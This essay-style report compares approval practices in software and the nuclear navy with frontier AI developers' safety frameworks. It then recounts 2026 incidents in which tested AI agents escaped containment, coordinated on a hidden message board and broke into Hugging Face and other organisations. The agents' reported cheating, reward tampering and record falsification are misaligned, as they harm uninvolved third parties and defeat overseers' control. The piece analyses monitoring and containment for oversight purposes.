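The best evidence against outside review comes from ordinary business software, where a team may release changes several times a day. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, surveys software workers about their methods and results. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 people reported how often their organisations released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly the organisation recovered. DORA then sorted the respondents into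 low, medium, high and elite performers.

People at organisations that required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group. DORA also looked for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes, and found no evidence of one. It suggests that slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in large batches, which are riskier than small ones.

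DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends having another team member review every change, running automated tests to find faults, and giving high-risk changes extra scrutiny. A teammate's review is quick, but it isn't independent.

These results need some caution. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached people who already knew its preferred methods. Respondents reported their own results. The analysis was based on correlations, and an organisation may set up an approval board because its software keeps failing. Slow releases also count towards a low performance rating, so part of the 2.6 may reflect only that approval takes time. The finding about failed changes matters more, because approval is supposed to prevent them.

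The FCA's review of British financial companies had firmer data, covering more than a million changes in 2019. The companies' approval boards passed over 90 percent of the major changes they examined, and some boards rejected none all year. About 3.8 percent of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. Major changes are harder, so the boards didn't necessarily make anything worse. But a board that rejects nothing probably has a very low *d*, unless engineers withdraw or repair weak proposals before they reach it.

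The companies also made more than 33,000 emergency changes, often with a shortened approval process. Only 1.5 percent of these caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. This looks like good evidence for skipping steps, although the FCA notes that some failures may not have been counted because an incident was already open.

The same data also offer some support for formal control. Companies whose arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents than those with newer arrangements. Small, frequent releases were also associated with fewer incidents, as DORA had found. The two findings are compatible, since a company can have stable rules about who is responsible for a change without sending every change to a committee.

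These results don't carry over to submersibles or rockets. DORA's best teams restore service in less than an hour after a bad change, so *L* is small for most of what they do, and even a short wait for approval can do more harm than it prevents. A team can't reverse a change to a pressure hull after the hull has failed with people inside. A software change that could do permanent harm, such as deleting the only copy of customers' records, is more like a change to the hull.

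In software, too, speed and reliability don't always go together. For years DORA had found that the fastest teams were the most stable. In 2024, according to TechTarget, it found that greater AI use was associated with slower delivery and less stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, linked AI use with faster delivery but still with less stability. DORA measured the effects differently in the two years, so the size of the change is uncertain. The 2025 survey didn't test outside approval, but its results suggest that teams produced code faster than their checks could handle.

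### Strict review at speed in the nuclear navy

A reactor leak on a submarine can't be reversed the way many software changes can. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which the Navy engineer Hyman Rickover ran for three decades, is therefore a useful test of whether strict technical control has to be slow.

In 1946, the knowledge needed for a power-producing reactor was scattered and buried in classified files, according to the Naval Submarine League. That June, a group of Navy officers and civilians went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn what they could. In 1948 the Navy made Rickover its liaison with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled reactors, which effectively put him in charge, according to *SSN-571 Nautilus*.

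Rickover's first reactor, a land-based prototype in Idaho, started up in the spring of 1953. The submarine Nautilus was launched early in 1954 and went to sea in 1955, about six and a half years after he took over. Kelly Johnson's group took almost as long to get the A-12 from contract to operational readiness. By 1962, the Navy was operating 27 nuclear submarines and three nuclear surface ships, according to *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974).

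Rickover saved time by overlapping the work. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he rejected the usual sequence of research followed by development and had the full-scale prototype built at the same time as the Nautilus. The designers were in Chicago and Pittsburgh, the prototype was in Idaho and the shipyard was in Connecticut, so he required the prototype and the submarine's power plant to have identical dimensions. On one inspection in Idaho, he noticed a coffee maker by the bulkhead and ordered it removed, presumably because the submarine would have no room for one there.

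Building the Nautilus concurrently with its prototype reactor carried the usual risk of having to rebuild a half-finished ship. But the prototype gave engineers nearly two years to find faults on land before the Nautilus sailed. The first stage of the N1 rocket never had this kind of whole-system test.

The safety record is very good. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) reports no reactor-related accident that caused deaths at sea. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* gives the programme's own totals as 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years by 2025. By the formula used earlier for rockets, 7,700 reactor-years without a fatal reactor accident mean that the true rate of such accidents is below about one in 2,570 reactor-years, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation treats all the reactors as alike, although Seapower's *Naval Reactors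 Celebrates 75 Years* counts 33 core designs.

Most of these figures come from the programme or its supporters, and the wording leaves out accidents that killed nobody. It also leaves out the submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy thought that seawater from a failed pipe had probably shut down the reactor, leaving the crew without the power to reach the surface. By that account, the reactor's shutdown didn't cause the accident but may have helped make it fatal.

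Rickover's system was strict but not independent in the sense used here. A small headquarters staff controlled the laboratories, shipyards and suppliers and could refuse contractors' work, but it was also responsible for getting the ships built. Department of Energy (2021) describes an arrangement that still puts design, safety, and crew selection and training under one director. Johnson also had nearly complete control of his projects, but Rickover's responsibility lasted through decades of operation. Rickover would still be in charge when a hidden defect appeared, so he had a strong reason to count the whole of *L*.

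Rickover had other advantages that few managers can expect. The U.S. Naval Institute (1960) refers to the programme's "large expenditures" and long years of research. The Soviet submarine threat helped persuade the Atomic Energy Commission to commit itself. Congress also protected him. Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* recounts that when the Navy left him off its list of new admirals in 1953, which would have forced him to retire, the Senate held up the list.

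Rickover's naval reactor programme is good evidence that strict technical review can coexist with speed when one office has the money, authority and time for both. It is weaker evidence that a single powerful manager can replace outside review, because it covers only one such manager and there was no programme with the same resources and an independent reviewer to compare it with.

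## How frontier AI developers review their own models

The frontier AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their own safety rules and judge their own results. Hyman Rickover's office did the same for naval reactors, writing the technical rules and then judging whether each reactor met them. The AI developers have less settled engineering knowledge to draw on than Rickover's office built up, and they compete with one another for customers.

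Each company publishes a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the steps it will take if it finds them. The frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

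### Before and during training

A developer trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The developer then usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to make success more likely.

Before training, developers have no model to test, so they have to base any safety decision on forecasts. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework requires a sign-off before a training run begins, but managers can still put one on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened its safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, who runs safety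 research at OpenAI, as saying staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until they met the new requirements.

OpenAI's framework has the strictest written rule for this stage. It tracks three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by breaking into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

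Under its safety framework, OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a given capability level and whether the safeguards are good enough. In August 2026 it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model called Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and continued evaluating the model. The framework therefore restrained OpenAI, though OpenAI chose how much work to stop.

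Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers, with an alert threshold below each one to give early warning. Staff check saved versions of a model during training. If a model becomes able to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, Google must protect the model's weights from theft or judge that existing security is adequate. Google doesn't have to add safeguards against misuse until it releases the model.

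OpenAI now relies mostly on containment during training. It restructured its research systems after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes closed computing environments with no live internet, which OpenAI tests by having its strongest models constantly try to escape. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models monitor its reasoning and actions, and the system alerts a human if something seems to need intervention. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Only OpenAI employees can stop a model at this stage.

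### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. At this stage, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. A model that acts against its developers' intentions can therefore do serious harm before it reaches customers.

OpenAI's November post requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its older framework was narrower. It covered agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance, and it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

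Google's framework doesn't require safeguards against misuse for internal deployment, because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions deal well enough with dishonest employees. The framework does require a review of "high-risk" internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research or get around basic oversight.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use and filters that can block some actions. It sets out its argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, the first being that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The numbered claims make it easier for critics to see what the company believes and challenge a specific point. Anthropic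 also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review in the report. This may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, since a model with a hidden fault might not report it.

Two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, doubt that such safeguards have been the norm. Alan Chan told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He and his colleague Sam Manning had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so they aren't hostile outsiders. Chan didn't cite a specific case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without the usual safeguards during tests in which the models broke into other organisations' systems.

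Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in tests. To learn what a criminal could get out of a model, they have to test a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework requires. These tests need stronger containment than ordinary use because the model may attempt almost anything. This reason for switching off safeguards doesn't apply when staff use a model for everyday work. The acknowledged cases all come from tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday use. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

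### Approval for public release

OpenAI's framework sets out the most detailed chain of decisions. Staff first run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside testing. If the model reaches the High level, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

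The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. That person also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster". A committee of the board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can raise concerns and ask for a summary of the test results, but only the board can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

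OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Its November post gives the same bodies a role but says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

Google staff assess a new frontier model before its first external release, but the company can skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Google's framework doesn't identify this body or its members. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, welcomes the new edition's tougher security standard but calls the governance section thin.

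Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models would move in September from DeepMind, which builds the models, to the division that handles public policy and government relations. Separating them from the developers should make it easier for them to report bad news. But the policy division also has a reason to want reassuring results, because it has to present them to governments.

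Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that four parties can veto big advances in capability: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The trust makes this the most independent of the three arrangements on paper. But he points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

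| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026; some thresholds changed since | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who tests | Staff; outside testers if OpenAI thinks the model warrants it | Staff; outsiders can earn rewards for getting past safeguards | Staff; outside experts "as needed" |
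| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the chief executive | Outside reviewers are to comment on risk reports | Internal and outside experts |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive or delegate | Company leadership, subject to the vetoes below | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Who else can stop it | Board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, for big advances | Not stated |
| Internal use | Safety review first, under the November 2026 post | Review before internal deployment | Review of high-risk uses only |
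| If a rival has released a similarly dangerous model | May lower safeguards, but must say so and stay stricter than the rival | No longer promises to stop development | May count its own release as adding less risk |

The last row of the table matters because of the race described earlier, in which each team cuts its precautions to keep up with the others. If every company measures its risk against its rivals, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition limits this because a company that must stay stricter than its rival can't lower its standard to the rival's level.

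Anthropic's policy change caused the most argument. The company had previously promised to delay development that might be dangerous. Under the new policy, it won't stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, but thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on when making decisions.

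If one careful company stops alone, its rivals will probably build the same thing anyway. But a safety rule that lapses when a competitor breaks it gives little protection during a race, when people need it most.

### How closely this resembles an exempt team

Each of the three companies writes its own standard, runs its own tests and approves the result. This matches the third kind of exemption described at the start, from independent safety approval. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the safety advisers and decides when to release models, much as Kelly Johnson's first rule put the manager responsible for the deadline in charge of testing.

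In one respect AI developers face less outside control than Johnson did. Each Lockheed aircraft had one main customer, who agreed the specification in advance and could refuse delivery. A company that sells a model to millions of people has no such customer, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm never agreed to use it. Johnson also needed the customer's permission to depart from military standards, while AI developers had hardly any technical standards for frontier models to depart from.

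AI developers otherwise look quite different from the Skunk Works. Google's risk assessors alone outnumber the 20 to 30 managers who ran the F-117 programme at its height, so a large AI company can employ full-time specialists who test models without building them.

AI developers also publish far more than the Air Force did about the F-117, which it hid for years. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, of matching all the participants in the company's reward programme at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months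 early. The company chose the target, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but readers can check its claim against the original goal.

Publishing a rule makes it harder to change quietly, but a company can still change it. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts four editions of Google's framework in 23 months. Frequent revision is reasonable in a young field, and the newest edition tightened some of the rules. But frequent revision also means that a model that fails this year's standard might pass next year's, so each change needs a stated reason.

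### The December 2025 assessment

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process.

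Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent, so many of the gaps could be closed without new science. The gap between the median and the best existing practices was largest in governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. This makes sense, because companies can copy governance practices such as audit departments from banks, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers that need testing.

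The 12 companies scored lowest on having people whose job is to challenge management. A typical bank has an executive responsible for risk, who can argue against a profitable decision, and internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the rules. The median score for having such an executive was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework clearly gives the final decision to the chief executive, which doesn't add much independence.

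All of the companies also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that aren't already on their lists.

These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, so a careless company that promises a lot could outscore a cautious one with a short document. The scores also depend on judgment, and the benchmark came from SaferAI's own earlier work. The scores predate the 2026 changes at all three companies, including Anthropic's weaker pledge and OpenAI's extra reviews. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The gap in governance is therefore more informative than the ranking, and companies could largely close it by hiring people and giving them authority.

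The written commitments also have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a commitment to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

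### Shorter tests from 2023 to 2025

Newspapers have reported that competition was shortening safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the final safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

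OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o sounds very different. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to versions of the model for several months before release. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders tried a series of unfinished versions. Testers can learn a lot from months with an early version, but someone still has to check whether the last changes created a new problem. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers skipped a repeat test of this kind after correcting its wiring.

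OpenAI's April 2025 framework presents automated testing as a necessity because the company could improve its models more often than before. OpenAI wanted quick tests that could keep pace, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check that the quick tests still worked. The design is sensible if the deeper studies happen, because a low score on a quick test can show that a model hasn't reached a danger level only if somebody has recently checked what a low score means.

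In a November 2026 post, OpenAI says that safety cases and stronger evidence requirements now slow its releases, and it gives GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it held back, as an example. Little public evidence shows how many days each test now takes, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the lost testing time has been restored.

### David Robinson's criticism

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Indian Express quotes his view that "the time for trial and error is over". He thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and that it rushes from one launch to the next without enough care.

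Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in backups so that one broken part or human mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his argument that AI companies have far fewer such backups, even though losing control of an AI system could do much more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

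An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had done both by then, but Robinson's complaint was that it acts after something has gone wrong, and much of what it has since announced supports him. In its November post, OpenAI dates the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in, although it said in August that its changes weren't only a response to that incident.

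Robinson's account is one insider's judgment of a culture, and the press reports of his essay give no count of the checks that OpenAI skipped. The comparison with aviation needs care because aircraft engineers also learned many of their rules by trial and error, from crashes, and the 737 MAX shows that a mature review system can fail when reviewers don't know what has changed. Robinson's best point is that some errors could be too large to learn from, since an industry can learn from an accident only if enough people and institutions survive it.

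### The case for gradual release

Some developers deliberately use trial and error to make their models safer. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) names "iterative deployment" as one of the foundations of its framework. This means releasing a system in steps, watching how people use it and improving the safeguards before the next step. Google took this approach in September 2026 when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It planned to give the US government access first and collect feedback from testers before a wider release, according to the Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*.

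Releasing a model to a small group first can work better than a longer review. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives a harmful answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If the company releases the model to 5,000 people who each have ten conversations a day, the fault should appear about every two days. If it had released the model straight to 100 million people at the same rate of use, the fault would have appeared about 10,000 times a day. A small release can therefore reveal a rare fault while it affects few people, provided that someone notices and reports it.

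Real users also try things that no tester would think of, such as connecting a model to new software or finding a wording that gets past its safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) also reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A reviewer could spend another six months on such a model and learn little about how it behaves with customers. In engineering, the second flight of the Saturn V similarly revealed faults that ground tests had missed.

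Gradual release offers less protection when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. By the same arithmetic, the harmful answer still appears within days among 5,000 users. The company can apologise for a rude reply and fix the fault, but if the answer gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon, the small release has only limited the number of people who might ask for it. That limit provides some protection when the company has chosen its first users carefully, though a user with bad intentions has no reason to report the fault.

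The argument for gradual release is strong for everyday faults but much weaker for the severe harms that the frameworks exist to prevent. OpenAI largely concedes this in its framework. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and in those cases learning from the first failure comes too late. A footnote adds that past releases can't provide all the evidence about harms that have never happened, and that such harms may need significant safeguards in advance.

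Gradual release offers less protection when a model can cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a slower public release wouldn't have helped. Developers can apply the same idea earlier, as OpenAI now does, by starting a model in a closed environment and giving it more access only after each review. But this is safe only if the model can't get out, so the containment has to work before testing begins.

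## AI test incidents and training pauses in 2026

During a routine OpenAI test of hacking skill in July 2026, containment failed and the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Many of them were stuck on tasks that probably had no solution.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a security flaw in software and use it to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it already sold, and a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with hacking. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

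The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but continued. Some agents refused to take part.

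Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a few accounts on other companies' services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The harm was small compared with that of a plane crash, but it affected a company that had no part in the test.

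Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Many agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but assumed in their reasoning that the grading software would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores.

### Three warnings before the attack

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another during training. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who later handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was.

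On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity then put that service out of action on 4 July. Staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the people leading the response still didn't know that the board mattered. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart and had a new message board by the end of 8 July.

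Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, after a separate alert about its network. It disclosed this publicly a day later.

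The decision of 27 June is the most instructive of these because the staff who made it had already found the message board. To use invented figures, if stopping the test for two days would have cost $200,000 and a break-in would have cost $20 million, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 1 in 100. The staff may have had good reasons to think it was lower. A team that stops work at every alert gets little done, and nobody has published how many similar alerts the staff received that month.

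*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure for the most serious alerts, under which staff must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before the change, in June, the test could continue unless somebody thought it had to stop. The new rule will cause some unnecessary stops, but it will make the decision much easier for a tired engineer on night duty.

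### The checks that were missing

OpenAI already had software that might have caught the attack. It checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The company wasn't monitoring the ExploitGym tests this way.

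A filter that blocks hacking would distort a test of a model's hacking ability, so there is a case for switching it off. That case doesn't apply to monitoring, which would leave the results mostly unaffected if it didn't intervene. The more likely obstacle to monitoring is the computing power it requires, which OpenAI now puts at roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the monitored models.

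OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the company used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Any monitor should do well on the case used to improve it, so the estimate, even if correct, is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident, which may look different.

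The test also still included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The test's creators have said that some may be unsolvable. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A person would eventually give up on an impossible task, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and let some agents use far more computing power than its customers can buy.

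Training was partly at fault. OpenAI found afterwards that agents had sometimes earned rewards for tampering with their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. The rewards made them more likely to do it again, and the behaviour became more common during one training run. OpenAI tries to fix broken training tasks, but there are so many that it misses some. In a July post, OpenAI described a persistent new model that often looked for ways to act outside its test environment, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

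### How independent the investigation was

Two of the three outside investigators work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents had done, far more than outsiders usually see.

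OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work. The investigators therefore had little to say about the alert of 27 June. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

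Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledge that the model made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it misled them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records, apparently as experiments.

The reviewers also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any reviewer who needs the company's permission to come back is in the same position. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation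 Safety Board gets.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should go beyond the six-day one by tracing misbehaviour to specific training runs and judging whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. For comparison, the American report on the Titan appeared more than two years after the submersible was lost. The six-day investigation was still useful because it produced a detailed public account within seven weeks of the attack and gave outsiders a second opinion on the agents' motives.

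### Anthropic's tests and the outside testers

Anthropic announced similar incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations. The company blamed misconfigured tests, the earliest from April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

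The two companies' failures call for different safeguards. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that the company had tested, using flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic's account points to a setup mistake, more like the crossed wires on the F-117. A second person with a checklist has a good chance of catching a wrong setting but can't catch an undiscovered flaw. Protecting against undiscovered flaws requires several independent barriers and someone watching the test.

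According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some of its training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems. It also agreed to an independent review by METR. OpenAI made largely the same changes, which suggests that both companies had lacked similar safeguards.

Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the danger, because the tester has to contain the model too. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and refer to an incident report by the AI Security Institute. A tester with several customers could easily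 repeat the same mistake on all their models. An outside tester judges results more independently, but somebody still has to inspect its equipment.

### The test as a hazardous operation

Engineers have long treated some tests as dangerous. A rocket engine can explode on its test stand, so they keep people away and decide beforehand who can stop the firing. AI companies had less reason to take such precautions when the models they tested could only produce text. They focused their safeguards on products for customers and treated tests as a way to gather evidence for release decisions.

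A model that can break into other companies' computers needs something like a flight readiness review before the test begins. A reviewer could ask whether every task has a solution, whether the barriers still work after the latest repair, whether anyone is watching the agents, and who has the authority to stop them. OpenAI would have had trouble answering at least three of those questions on 7 July. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

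Companies run so many tests that requiring a committee to meet before each one would slow down the work that is supposed to reveal dangers. It would make more sense to approve a type of test once and require a new approval when the model gets much stronger or the equipment changes. The restart after the July repair would have needed a new approval under that rule.

### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

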